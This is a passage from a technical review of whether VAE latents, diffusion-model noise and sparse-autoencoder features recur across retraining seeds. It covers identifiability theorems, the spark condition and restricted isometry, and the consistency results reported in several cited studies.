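With 50 latents, the averages would fall from about 0.70 to between 0.63 and 0.65. With 200 latents, they would fall to between 0.39 and 0.43. The lowest single value, 0.36, would become 0.22, about the same as for a random rotation.

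The correction would not change the comparison between families, because it enlarges every difference by the same factor of 55/45 and so leaves the ranks and p-values unchanged. The conclusion that side information made little difference therefore doesn't depend on the counting method, although the conclusion that the runs were highly consistent does to some extent.

### What these scores mean for a label

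The runs clearly have something in common. Even after the correction, the averages are well above those for a random rotation of all the latents. They are also well above chance, which is 0.05 for 200 latents and 5,000 test images according to the approximate formula of Joshi and colleagues.

An average of 0.65 over 50 latents could mean that half the latents return almost unchanged and the rest are noise, in which case a researcher could transfer half the labels. It could also mean that each run randomly rotates groups of five to ten latents, which could produce an average between 0.61 and 0.74. A researcher could then transfer hardly any labels.

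Willetts and Paige mention values "often >0.9". These must come from individual best-matched latents or from the affine-aligned score, since no average over all latents exceeds 0.84. If they come from individual latents, they are evidence for the first situation.

Correlated latents would also raise the scores. Locatello and colleagues found that many VAE variants produce latents that are uncorrelated only when sampled from the encoder's distribution. The encoder's means remained correlated, and for most methods the correlation increased with the regularization strength. These means serve as the representation, and Willetts and Paige compare them. The random-rotation baseline assumes no correlation, so it may be too low for these models.

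Latents that the decoder ignores can also raise an iVAE's score. The encoder does best to copy the prior for such a latent, and an iVAE's prior depends on the class label, so the latent's encoder mean may be an arbitrary function of the ten classes. With 200 of these latents in each run, the best pairing of two unrelated runs would score well over 0.7, because there would be so many candidates to match. This might help explain the 0.84 on MNIST, if the encoder received the label and the prior means varied by class. It can't have happened in every case, because the lowest score also came from iVAEs with 200 latents.

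### Do the runs find the same clusters?

Willetts and Paige attribute VaDE's consistency to clusters that recur in every run and replace the labels.

Two of Willetts and Paige's results count against consistent clusters as the main explanation. Plain VAEs, which have no clusters, were almost as consistent. In a separate experiment, they replaced the learned clusters with arbitrary ones. They computed seven random sums and differences of the pixel values, and used the seven signs to assign each image to one of 128 clusters. Every run drew new random sums, so no two runs had the same clusters. The runs still reached what they call "respectable" MCC values, though lower than those of VaDE. Consistent clusters may add something, but most of the agreement must have another source.

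The cluster explanation fits the results better on simulated data, which had five sources in 20 segments, mixed by a four-layer network of leaky ReLU units. The iVAE had more than the 11 segments its guarantee requires, yet VaDE recovered the true sources at least as well without knowing the segments. The theorem Kivva and colleagues proved a year later offers a reason, since it covers data like these, which come from a mixture of Gaussians passed through an injective piecewise affine function.

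In this experiment, VaDE runs that reached a better value of the training objective also recovered the sources better. Locatello and colleagues found no dependable relation between the training objective and disentanglement scores on images. Choosing the run with the best objective value may therefore work when the data come from the assumed model, and fail otherwise.

### How encoder noise fixes the axes

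All three families of models also have an encoder that adds independent noise to each latent. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) shows that this noise makes some axes better than others.

The edges of the white squares illustrate how. Suppose that position varies three times as much as half-width, so that with standardised latents $a$ and $b$ the left edge is $3a - b$ and the right edge is $3a + b$. The encoder adds noise with variance $v_a$ to $a$ and $v_b$ to $b$. This shifts the decoded edges and increases the expected squared error by

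$$18v_a + 2v_b.$$

When the noise is small, the penalty on encoding information depends on the noise only through the product $v_a v_b$. With this product fixed at 0.0001, the error reaches its minimum of 0.12 at $v_a = 0.0033$ and $v_b = 0.03$. The encoder encodes position more precisely than width because position moves the edges a lot.

Rotating the latents by 45 degrees changes the edges to $(4a' + 2b')/\sqrt{2}$ and $(2a' + 4b')/\sqrt{2}$, and the noise adds $10v_{a'} + 10v_{b'}$. With the same product, the smallest possible error is 0.20. Both latents now affect the error equally, so the encoder can't reduce it by encoding one less precisely than the other. Rolínek and colleagues work through a similar example in which a 45-degree rotation raises the minimum from 24.5 to 52.4.

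For a linear decoder with $d$ latents, let $c_j$ be the column of the decoder matrix that latent $j$ multiplies. The smallest error for a given information penalty is

$$d\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{d} \|c_j\|^2\, v_j\Big)^{1/d}.$$

The penalty fixes the product of the variances, so the best rotation is the one with the smallest product of column lengths. By Hadamard's inequality, this product is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. If the perpendicular columns also have different lengths, they determine the axes up to order and sign, and these are the axes of principal component analysis.

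For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues prove a local version. They let the encoder's means change only by rotation, and minimise a logarithmic form of the error that the noise causes. At every optimum, small changes in different latents move the output in perpendicular directions. The proof assumes that each latent is either very precise or ignored by the decoder, an assumption that held for more than 90% of training time in all their tests.

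The mechanism has no effect when two directions matter equally, as position and half-width did in the earlier version of this example.

To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues trained models whose encoder could add correlated noise. Such an encoder can rotate its noise along with the latents, so the preference for particular axes should disappear. The table gives the distance of the decoder from perpendicularity, where 0 is perfect:

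| Model | dSprites | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE with independent noise | 1.08 | 1.59 | 1.36 |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.62 | 1.83 | 1.87 |
| VAE with correlated noise | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2.02 |
| Random decoder | 1.86 | 2.11 | 2.11 |

Independent noise brought the decoder closer to perpendicular on every dataset, and models without it were closer to a random decoder. On images, however, the noise only partly fixed the axes. On MNIST, the VAE covered only about a quarter of the distance from a random decoder to a perfectly perpendicular one.

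Rolínek and colleagues were trying to explain disentanglement and did not measure agreement between runs. But if the data determine the best axes, every run should move towards the same ones. The plain autoencoders that Willetts and Paige trained on CIFAR-10 fit this account, since they have no encoder noise and their MCC values were not particularly high. The comparison is imperfect because their latents formed an 8-by-8 grid.

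Partly fixed axes would also explain why seeds still matter. The β-VAEs of Rolínek and colleagues had a disentanglement score of 0.33 on dSprites, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs. Runs whose decoders were closer to perpendicular tended to score higher.

### Is the metric lenient, or the theory too strict?

The identifiability theorems do not cover the encoder or its bias toward particular axes, so in this respect the theory is stricter than practice requires.

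However, the experiments do not show that labels can be kept without a guarantee. A guarantee up to signed permutation implies an MCC of 1, and no family came close. Even the iVAEs lacked that guarantee, because they had only ten labels.

The fully connected VaDEs came closer to having such a guarantee. Their Gaussian mixture prior and leaky ReLU decoders, whose layers never narrowed, met the main conditions of Kivva and colleagues, except those on the noise. The plain VAEs had the same decoders but a guarantee only up to rotation. Yet the VaDEs averaged 0.60 and the plain VAEs 0.59. Either training did not reach the optimum at which the guarantee would apply, or encoder noise already accounted for most of the consistency these models can achieve.

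The leniency of the metric seems the more important problem. The average may include self-comparisons, correlated latents can inflate it, and it hides which latents match, so it only weakly supports any particular label. A better experiment would retrain the same models with independent and with correlated encoder noise, and report the match of each latent separately. If the mechanism of Rolínek and colleagues is responsible, the models with independent noise should be clearly more consistent.

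### Retraining in cosmology and climate science

Scientists who interpret a VAE's latents have started to retrain their models as a check. *One latent to fit them all* (2025) concerns baryonic feedback, the process by which black holes and exploding stars push gas around, changing how matter clusters. The data came from 5,072 simulations of four types. A VAE compressed the effect of feedback in each simulation into two latents. One tracks the growth of black holes, and the other mainly tracks supernova feedback.

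The researchers trained ten models with the same settings and matched their latents by order and sign. The average correlation between matched latents was at least 0.6 for every pair of models, and the mean was 0.84. They take this as evidence of robust reproducibility.

With only two latents, 0.84 is weak evidence that each latent keeps its meaning. Two uncorrelated latents of equal variance would average 0.90 after a uniformly random rotation. If one had three times the standard deviation of the other, the average would be about 0.82. The latents here are plausibly uncorrelated and similar in variance, because the training objective penalises dependence and pulls each latent towards a standard Gaussian. But the researchers computed the correlations on all four types of simulation, including one with extreme feedback that the model had not seen in training, where this may not hold. The 0.84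 may also include each model's comparison with itself, in which case the average between different models is 0.82.

None of this shows that the axes were arbitrary. In a principal component analysis of the same data, the first component explains 70–80% of the variance and the second 10–15%. Because these shares differ so much, encoder noise should favour particular axes. The MCC doesn't show whether the axes are arbitrary or not. A more informative check would be to compute how strongly each latent in each of the ten models correlates with black hole mass and with the strength of supernova winds. If the pattern were the same in all ten, the physical labels would still apply after retraining.

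A climate study, *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder* (2026), reports reproducibility separately for each latent. It compares a reference run with other members of a 50-seed ensemble, matches the 20 latents by order and sign, and gives the mean and spread of each latent's correlations. Reproducibility differed between latents, and the paper suggests a link with El Niño, the dominant source of variability in the region. Readers can use these per-latent results to judge which labels to trust. A random rotation of 20 uncorrelated latents with equal variance would give an average correlation of at most about 0.50, so a latent's correlation needs to be well above that.

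In *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (July 2026), Shi trained every model from ten seeds but reported only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error in each family (seed 1 for the plain VAEs and seed 10 for the β-VAEs). Shi describes the encoding patterns of the two as "markedly different" and attributes this to the seeds. But the two families also had different training objectives, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the seed from that of the objective. Shi acknowledges that this protocol shows a model's best performance rather than its expected performance. Reporting all ten runs would have allowed 45 pairwise comparisons between seeds for every model.

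Researchers often want to draw further conclusions from the latents, and these need their own retraining tests. Syrota and colleagues, for example, found that the distances between cell types changed from run to run. In the bridge experiment, Wang and colleagues also compared which latents influence each other over time. The resulting graphs had an average agreement of 0.877 across 45 pairs of runs, but most possible connections were absent in every run, and these matching absences raised the score. Wang and colleagues caution that the spread across the pairs is not a standard error, because the pairs come from only ten runs.

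### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, now a common way to generate images, behave very differently from VAEs when retrained. They start from pure noise and remove a little at each step until an image remains. If the procedure adds no further randomness, each starting noise leads to exactly one image, so the noise serves as the latent vector.

The usual training task is to predict the clean image $x$ from a noisy copy $y$, with squared error as the loss. This has a single best answer, the average of all images that could have produced that noisy copy. For Gaussian data with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best answer is

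$$\mathbb{E}[x\,|\,y] = m + \Sigma\,(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y - m).$$

This formula leaves no freedom to rotate the noise coordinates, because they are the same as the image's, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A VAE, by contrast, learns its own latent coordinates. Two optimal diffusion models therefore turn the same noise into the same image.

Trained models come close to this. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that the Gaussian statistics of the data account for much of the agreement between diffusion models trained on different data. It contrasts diffusion models with models that may learn rotated latent coordinates, where the same latent vector need not produce similar outputs from one trained model to another.

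How closely two models agree depends on the noise level and the amount of training data. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compared two models trained on separate sets of images, a harder test than changing the seed, by giving both the same noisy images. With a lot of noise, the models removed it in almost the same direction. With very little noise and at most 1,000 training images, the cosine similarity of their directions fell towards 0, because each model reverted to the images it had memorised. With 10,000 or more training images, the similarity never fell below about 0.55.

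Many diffusion models also add fresh noise at every step, and this has to match too. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (November 2026) compares the outputs of pretrained models for small face images. When two models received the same sequence of added noise, their images had an average cosine similarity of 0.91. With different sequences, the average was 0.02. The starting noise mattered much less. When the added noise matched, the similarity was 0.93 with the same starting noise and 0.89 with different starting noise. An experimenter who fixed only the starting noise would wrongly conclude that the models had nothing in common.

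This consistency is of limited use for interpretation. A single coordinate of the noise belongs to one pixel and has no meaning worth labeling. Directions in the noise can be more useful. The random matrix study reports that changing the noise along the principal components of the dataset has interpretable effects, such as suppressing an image's background. Since the data determine those components, a label on such a direction has a good chance of still applying after retraining. The same isn't true of activations inside the network, because two models can turn the same noise into the same image while their hidden layers represent it differently.

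## When sparsity makes a sparse autoencoder's dictionary unique

Only sparsity, the requirement that a few directions account for each activation, could make two runs of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learn the same dictionary. An SAE's decoder is just a matrix, and unlike a VAE, an SAE has no prior that could fix its latent dimensions.

### From activation to code and back

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ with $m$ entries and computes

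$$z = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b'.$$

The columns of $D$ are the $n$ directions of the dictionary. The code $z$ holds one coefficient per direction, and the function $\sigma$ sets most coefficients to zero. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ should be close to $x$. Song and colleagues used SAEs with 16,384 directions for Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 entries.

The standard SAE uses a ReLU for $\sigma$ and adds a sparsity penalty to the squared error:

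$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

Ideally, the penalty would be on the number of nonzero coefficients, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that number has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it. The sum of absolute values has a useful derivative, but penalising it also shrinks coefficients that ought to be large. This penalty also requires directions of fixed length, since an SAE could otherwise halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every direction.

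A TopK SAE needs no penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest coefficients, sets the rest to zero and minimises the squared error alone.

Older dictionary-learning algorithms search for a good code separately for each input. An SAE's encoder estimates the code in a single step, which makes it fast enough for hundreds of millions of tokens but less accurate.

### Three directions in a plane

A dictionary with more directions than the activation has entries can usually write the same vector in several ways. Take three directions in the plane, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the vector $(2, 1)$:

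$$2d_1 + d_2 = (2, 1), \qquad d_1 + \sqrt{2}\,d_3 = (2, 1).$$

Both codes use two directions and reconstruct the vector exactly. If the labels were "legal" for $d_1$, "French" for $d_2$ and "French legal text" for $d_3$, the two codes would give different explanations of the same activation. The standard SAE's penalty is lower for the second code, whose coefficients add up to 2.41 instead of 3. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ has the same loss for both codes.

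The dictionary isn't determined either. If coefficients can be negative, any two directions that aren't parallel can produce every vector in the plane. Another run could therefore learn three entirely different directions and also have zero error.

With $k = 1$ this freedom disappears. If the data lie on three lines through the origin, a dictionary of three directions can reconstruct them only if one direction lies along each line.

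### The spark condition

The general rule uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. A dictionary satisfies the spark condition at sparsity $k$ if no two different codes with at most $k$ nonzero coefficients give the same output. This is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2k.$$

If two different codes give the same output, their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero coefficients and $D$ maps it to zero, so some set of at most $2k$ directions is linearly dependent. Conversely, any linearly dependent set of at most $2k$ directions can be split into two groups of at most $k$, which gives two different codes with the same output.

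In the plane, any two of the three directions are linearly independent but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. The condition holds for $k = 1$ and fails for $k = 2$.

Any $m + 1$ vectors with $m$ entries are linearly dependent, so the spark can't exceed $m + 1$. Random directions almost surely reach this maximum. A random dictionary for Pythia-160M would satisfy the condition for up to 384 active features, far more than SAEs use. Verifying the condition for a given dictionary is harder, because computing the spark is NP-hard.

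### The uniqueness theorem and its sample size

The spark condition makes codes unique for a known dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that, with enough data, it makes the dictionary unique too. They construct a set of

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

codes, each with at most $k$ nonzero coefficients. Suppose a dictionary that satisfies the spark condition turns these codes into data. If a second dictionary of the same size reproduces the data exactly, also with at most $k$ directions per data point, then the two dictionaries differ only in the order and scale of their directions, and their codes match accordingly.

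The proof counts combinations:

1. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ active directions. For each choice, the data include $k\binom{n}{k}$ points, and any $k$ of them span the same $k$-dimensional space as the chosen directions.
2. The second dictionary also offers only $\binom{n}{k}$ choices, so at least $k$ of these points must share one.
3. Those $k$ points span the same space in both dictionaries. Every space spanned by $k$ directions of the first dictionary is therefore also spanned by $k$ directions of the second.
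4. Intersections of these spaces isolate single directions. With $k = 2$, for example, the plane of $d_1$ and $d_2$ meets the plane of $d_1$ and $d_3$ in the line along $d_1$. A combinatorial lemma shows that the second dictionary must have a direction along this line as well.

Song and colleagues apply this theorem to SAEs. Their version requires both dictionaries to satisfy the spark condition, although Hillar and Sommer require it for only one.

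Hillar and Sommer also have a version for random data, which needs fewer samples. The table shows both versions applied to two of Song and colleagues' experiments.

| Experiment | Directions $n$ | Active $k$ | Constructed codes | Random codes, for 95% certainty | Samples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 16 | 3 | 940,800 | 44,800 | 50,000 |
| Pythia-160M | 16,384 | 20 | about $10^{133}$ | about $3 \times 10^{68}$ | 500 million |

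For the synthetic data, $\binom{16}{3} = 560$ and $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$. The experiment has too few samples for the original theorem but just enough for the random version. For Pythia-160M, no conceivable dataset is large enough for either. The sample sizes in both versions are sufficient but not necessary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) later showed that data with only a polynomial number of different combinations can be enough.

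### Does training meet the theorem's conditions?

Song and colleagues argue that a TopK SAE's training objective leads it towards the conditions of the theorem. TopK guarantees sparsity, and training reduces the reconstruction error. They derive the spark condition from a "round-trip property", which means that the encoder can recover any code with at most $k$ nonzero coefficients from the decoder's output. Two different codes of this kind can't produce the same output, because the encoder can return only one of them.

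They prove the round-trip property by assuming zero reconstruction error on the training data and "reachability", which means that every possible sparse code is the code of some training input. They acknowledge that nobody can verify reachability on a finite dataset. In fact, no finite dataset can satisfy it, because there are infinitely many codes.

There is also a problem with the encoder. An encoder that applies one matrix and then TopK can't have the round-trip property if $k \ge 2$ and the dictionary has more directions than the activation has entries. Let directions $i$ and $j$ be active with coefficients $z_i$ and $z_j$, and let $w_i$ be row $i$ of the encoder matrix. The encoder must satisfy

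$$w_i^\top(z_i d_i + z_j d_j) + b_i = z_i$$

for all values of $z_i$ and $z_j$. This requires $w_i^\top d_i = 1$ and $w_i^\top d_j = 0$ for every other direction $j$, so $WD$ must be the $n \times n$ identity matrix. But $WD$ has rank at most $m$, which is smaller than $n$.

The learned dictionary may well satisfy the spark condition anyway, as random directions do, but the argument doesn't show that training a TopK SAE produces such a dictionary.

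The requirement of zero error matters more in practice. Nelson and colleagues scaled Pythia-160M's activations to length 1, and their TopK SAE still had a mean squared error of 0.166. Garfinkle and Hillar extend uniqueness to noisy data, and their results cover some dictionaries that fail the spark condition or are larger than necessary. But with noisy data, the dictionary is unique only within bounds that depend on the noise, so the learned dictionaries can differ widely when the error is large.

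Training can miss the true dictionary even when that dictionary satisfies the spark condition. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, generated 100,000 data points from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five directions active at a time. Plain TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.572 between runs and 0.479 to the true directions. The paper's ordered SAE is also trained to reconstruct the data from only its first few features, which tends to put the most useful ones first. Its average similarity was 0.664 between runs and 0.814 to the true directions.

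In theory, the ordering removes only the harmless freedom to renumber features. The gain presumably came from better training, since the reconstruction error also fell from 0.0257 to 0.0073. In an extension of Song and colleagues' synthetic test, however, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as the others.

### Song and colleagues' experiments

In their main synthetic test, Song and colleagues drew 16 random directions in eight dimensions and built each data point by combining three of them with random coefficients. The TopK SAE recovered the true directions with an MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard SAE. Two unrelated sets of random directions of this size would have an average MCC of up to about 0.68, so the standard SAE may have done no better than chance. The MCC between runs ended close to the MCC with the true directions, which supports using the between-run MCC when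 the true directions are unknown.

That agreement depended on giving the SAE the right number of directions, which nobody knows for a language model. With 80 true directions and a dictionary of 160, the learned directions had an MCC of 0.95 with the true ones but only 0.77 between runs. The spare directions gave each run several good matches for the same true direction, and these matches differed between runs.

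Song and colleagues then trained SAEs on two language models and compared runs with different seeds. The table includes three types besides the TopK and standard SAEs. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch of inputs, Gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE | MCC between runs, Pythia-160M | MCC between runs, Gemma-2-2B |
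|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The TopK scores of about 0.80 are far above chance, since two unrelated random dictionaries of the size used for Pythia-160M would average at most about 0.15. But the TopK scores are best cases, because Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest MCC. For TopK on Pythia-160M, this was $k = 20$, the smallest value they tried. The Gemma results come from only two seeds.

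The average also combines features with very different similarities. On Pythia-160M, TopK features active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51 to their match in the other run, compared with 0.96 for features active on more than 26,700 tokens per million.

Features with similar directions mostly had similar meanings too. Song and colleagues generated an explanation for each feature, and a language model rated the similarity of matched features' explanations on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, which made up 83% of all pairs, averaged 8.3. Pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. The ratings cover a sample of 20 pairs from each range.

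### A stable dictionary can still give unstable codes

All of these scores compare dictionaries. Someone who wants to know which features explain a particular answer also needs the codes to be consistent. Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee this. They construct a dictionary where, for every SAE encoder, another encoder gives exactly the same reconstructions but activates different features on some inputs.

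The construction extends the example in the plane. It contains two perpendicular directions and two tilted ones in the same plane, so either pair can produce every vector in that plane. The whole dictionary lies in a space of only $k$ dimensions, an extreme case chosen to violate the spark condition. The theorem shows that unstable codes can occur, but not that they are common.

Measurements suggest that they are common. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 directions and $k = 40$ on Pythia-160M and matched the features of different runs. The matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.813, almost the same as in Song and colleagues' experiment. For each input, the researchers then divided the number of features active in both runs by the number active in either. This ratio averaged only 0.398, or about 23 shared features out of 40.

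### Restricted isometry

The spark condition rules out two codes with exactly the same output, but SAEs also need a condition that rules out codes with nearly the same output. For example, two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are independent, yet replacing one with the other changes the output by only 0.14. An SAE with a typical reconstruction error of 0.4 could easily use either.

The restricted isometry property excludes such cases. It requires that

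$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$. To compare two codes with $k$ active features each, it must hold for up to $2k$ nonzero coefficients. If both codes reconstruct an input with an error of at most $\epsilon$, their outputs differ by at most $2\epsilon$, and therefore

$$\|z - z'\| \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

For the two nearly parallel directions, $\delta$ is at least 0.99, so the bound is at least 20 times the reconstruction error, compared with 2.8 times when $\delta = 0.5$.

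Nobody can check the property for a whole SAE dictionary, because with 4,096 directions and $k = 40$ there are about $10^{170}$ sets of 80 directions. Nelson and colleagues therefore introduce an approximate version, which has to hold only for combinations of features that occur in the data. For any two inputs, the inequality must hold for all codes that use only features active in at least one of them. The resulting guarantee applies to that data distribution and may fail for unusual inputs.

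They measure how well a set $S$ of directions meets the condition by

$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \ne j} (d_i^\top d_j)^2,$$

which is zero if the directions are perpendicular. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions it is about 0.10, and for the TopK SAE on Pythia-160M it was 0.183. The SAE's features therefore overlap more than random directions do. Barez and colleagues consider high overlap probably unavoidable in language models, because the features themselves are correlated.

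### The near-identifiability theorem

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to a signed permutation, under these conditions:

- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every input with an error of at most $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small enough.
- Both satisfy the approximate restricted isometry property with some $\delta < 1$.
- For every feature, some pair of inputs has only that feature in common, and no two features always occur together. If "New" and "York" always occurred together, an SAE could replace them with two mixtures of both.
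- For each combination of active features, the coefficients vary in all $k$ dimensions.

The proof uses the same geometry as Hillar and Sommer's. Each combination of active features spans a subspace, and a low error forces each subspace of one SAE to lie close to a subspace of the other. When two subspaces share a single feature, their intersection identifies it. The dictionaries differ by at most a constant times $\epsilon$, and so do the codes.

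After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in the proof assistant Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak. The proof needs $k$ varied inputs that share a combination of active features in both SAEs, but the assumption guaranteed this for only one SAE, so they replaced it with a stronger one. Lean has checked the error bounds, but not the step that derives the varied inputs from the new assumption.

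For activations of length 1 and $k = 40$, the limit on $\epsilon$ is at most about 0.0066, even if all the directions that occur together are perpendicular. A mean squared error of 0.166 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.41, more than 60 times the limit. The theorem identifies properties that should help consistency, but it does not guarantee it for current SAEs on language models.

### Three changes to the SAE

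Nelson and colleagues change the TopK SAE in three ways to bring it closer to the theorem's conditions.

*Signed features.* A TopK SAE usually allows only positive coefficients, so it needs two directions, $d$ and $-d$, to represent a concept and its opposite. This uses up capacity and creates pairs of perfectly collinear directions. The modified SAE keeps the $k$ coefficients with the largest absolute values, and their signs.

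The training loss includes a conditioning penalty, $\mathcal{R}(S)$, with a weight of 0.1. To find combinations that are likely to cause problems, the method takes the $2k$ largest coefficients for each input before the SAE discards any.

*A multistep encoder.* A single matrix multiplication handles overlapping directions badly. If the encoder in the plane simply measured how far $(2, 1)$ extends along each direction, it would get 2 for $d_1$, 1 for $d_2$ and 2.12 for $d_3$. TopK would then choose $d_1$ and $d_3$ with coefficients 2 and 2.12, although the correct ones are 1 and 1.41, because the encoder counts the part they share twice. The new encoder starts at $z^{(0)} = 0$ and repeats

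$$z^{(i)} = \mathrm{AbsTopK}_k\big(S z^{(i-1)} + W(x - b)\big)$$

five times, where $\mathrm{AbsTopK}_k$ is the signed version of TopK. The learned matrix $S$ (not the set of directions above) lets each step correct for overlaps between the features found so far.

### Almost perfect on synthetic data, worse on Pythia

For the synthetic test, Nelson and colleagues generated data from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. They added the three changes one after another and trained several SAEs of each kind with different seeds. Overlap is again the share of active features common to two runs.

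| SAE | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: overlap | Pythia-160M: dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| Signed features | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| Signed features and penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| All three changes | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

On synthetic data, the full model was almost perfectly consistent. Part of the improvement over TopK was expected because the synthetic coefficients were positive or negative with equal probability. An SAE limited to positive coefficients would need 8,192 directions to represent them, but it had only 4,096. The rest of the improvement came from the encoder. Before the multistep encoder was added, dictionaries from different runs already had a similarity of 0.93. With these same dictionaries, a slower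 search algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, found codes with an overlap of 0.91, so the ordinary encoder was limiting the SAE.

When the true directions came in clusters, which makes them harder to tell apart, the full model's overlap was 0.873.

On Pythia-160M, signed features alone gave the highest overlap, with about 31 of 40 features shared. The penalty reduced $\mathcal{R}(S)$ from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the level of random directions, but also lowered the overlap. The full model had the lowest reconstruction error and the lowest overlap. Results on DINOv2, an image model, were similar, except that the penalty raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585.

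Overlap counts a feature the same whether its coefficient is tiny or large. Nelson and colleagues also report the distance between the codes of two runs, relative to the codes' average length. On Pythia-160M, this distance was 0.492 for TopK, 0.212 for signed features and 0.297 for the full model. By this measure, the full model is more consistent than TopK, and many of the features on which its runs disagree must have small coefficients.

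Nelson and colleagues attribute the full model's poor overlap mainly to optimisation: the encoder can express good codes, but different training runs end at different solutions. They also suggest that the SAEs may be too small to represent the activations well. Another possibility is that the activations aren't sums of a few fixed directions, in which case many dictionaries could fit about equally well, even with perfect training. On Pythia-160M, orthogonal matching pursuit gave less consistent codes than the SAEs' own encoders for all four kinds of SAE, but adding the penalty to signed features raised matching pursuit's overlap from 0.398 to 0.472. Better conditioning therefore helped matching pursuit but not the trained encoder.

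Greater consistency did not make the SAEs more useful on SAEBench's standard tests. All four kinds detected known concepts about equally well, with accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909. The SAE with signed features, the most consistent on Pythia-160M, scored lowest at removing one concept without disturbing others (0.031, against 0.043 for TopK).

Barez and colleagues describe a different approach, in which researchers fine-tune the language model together with the SAE and keep the dictionary's directions nearly perpendicular, so that each activation has a unique code. The features then describe the fine-tuned model, and anyone interpreting the original model would still have to show that they apply to it.

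## How many sparse autoencoder features return under a new seed

Song and colleagues' average similarity of about 0.80 between TopK dictionaries doesn't measure how many labelled features would remain after retraining. To count them, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens of the model's own training text.

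An SAE feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between the two runs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature of the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, the two runs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,072 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

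### Nine runs of the same SAE

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. In a given run, 58% of features had no counterpart in a single other run, and about 35% had none in any of the other eight.

That is far more than the roughly 1% that would be missing from all eight other runs if each feature independently had the same 42% chance of appearing in each run. So some features return in many runs and others in almost none. As Paulo and Belrose added seeds, the share of features found in only one run fell slowly, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

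Many of the features found in only one run had good explanations. Besides the Supreme Court feature, one example was active on definite articles and other words typical of legal language, and its explanation scored 0.91 out of 1. Its best match in the second run was active on punctuation and short connecting words, and the two directions had a similarity of only 0.27.

Larger dictionaries and more active features per input lowered the share of features that returned under a new seed, and longer training raised it. The share was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

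### Reappearance probability

With only two runs, a feature either has a counterpart or doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, so that they could estimate a probability for every feature. They took one run as the anchor and compared each of its decoder directions $d_i$ with all the directions $d_j^{(r)}$ in each other run $r$:

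$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(r)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

A feature with a match in 76 of the 95 other runs has a reappearance probability of 0.80. The average probability was about 0.75, so a typical pair of runs shared about three quarters of their features by this rule.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their comparison of SAE types, 52% of the features in this setting were stable and 10% unstable, which leaves 38% in between. (Another of their tables gives 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same setting.)

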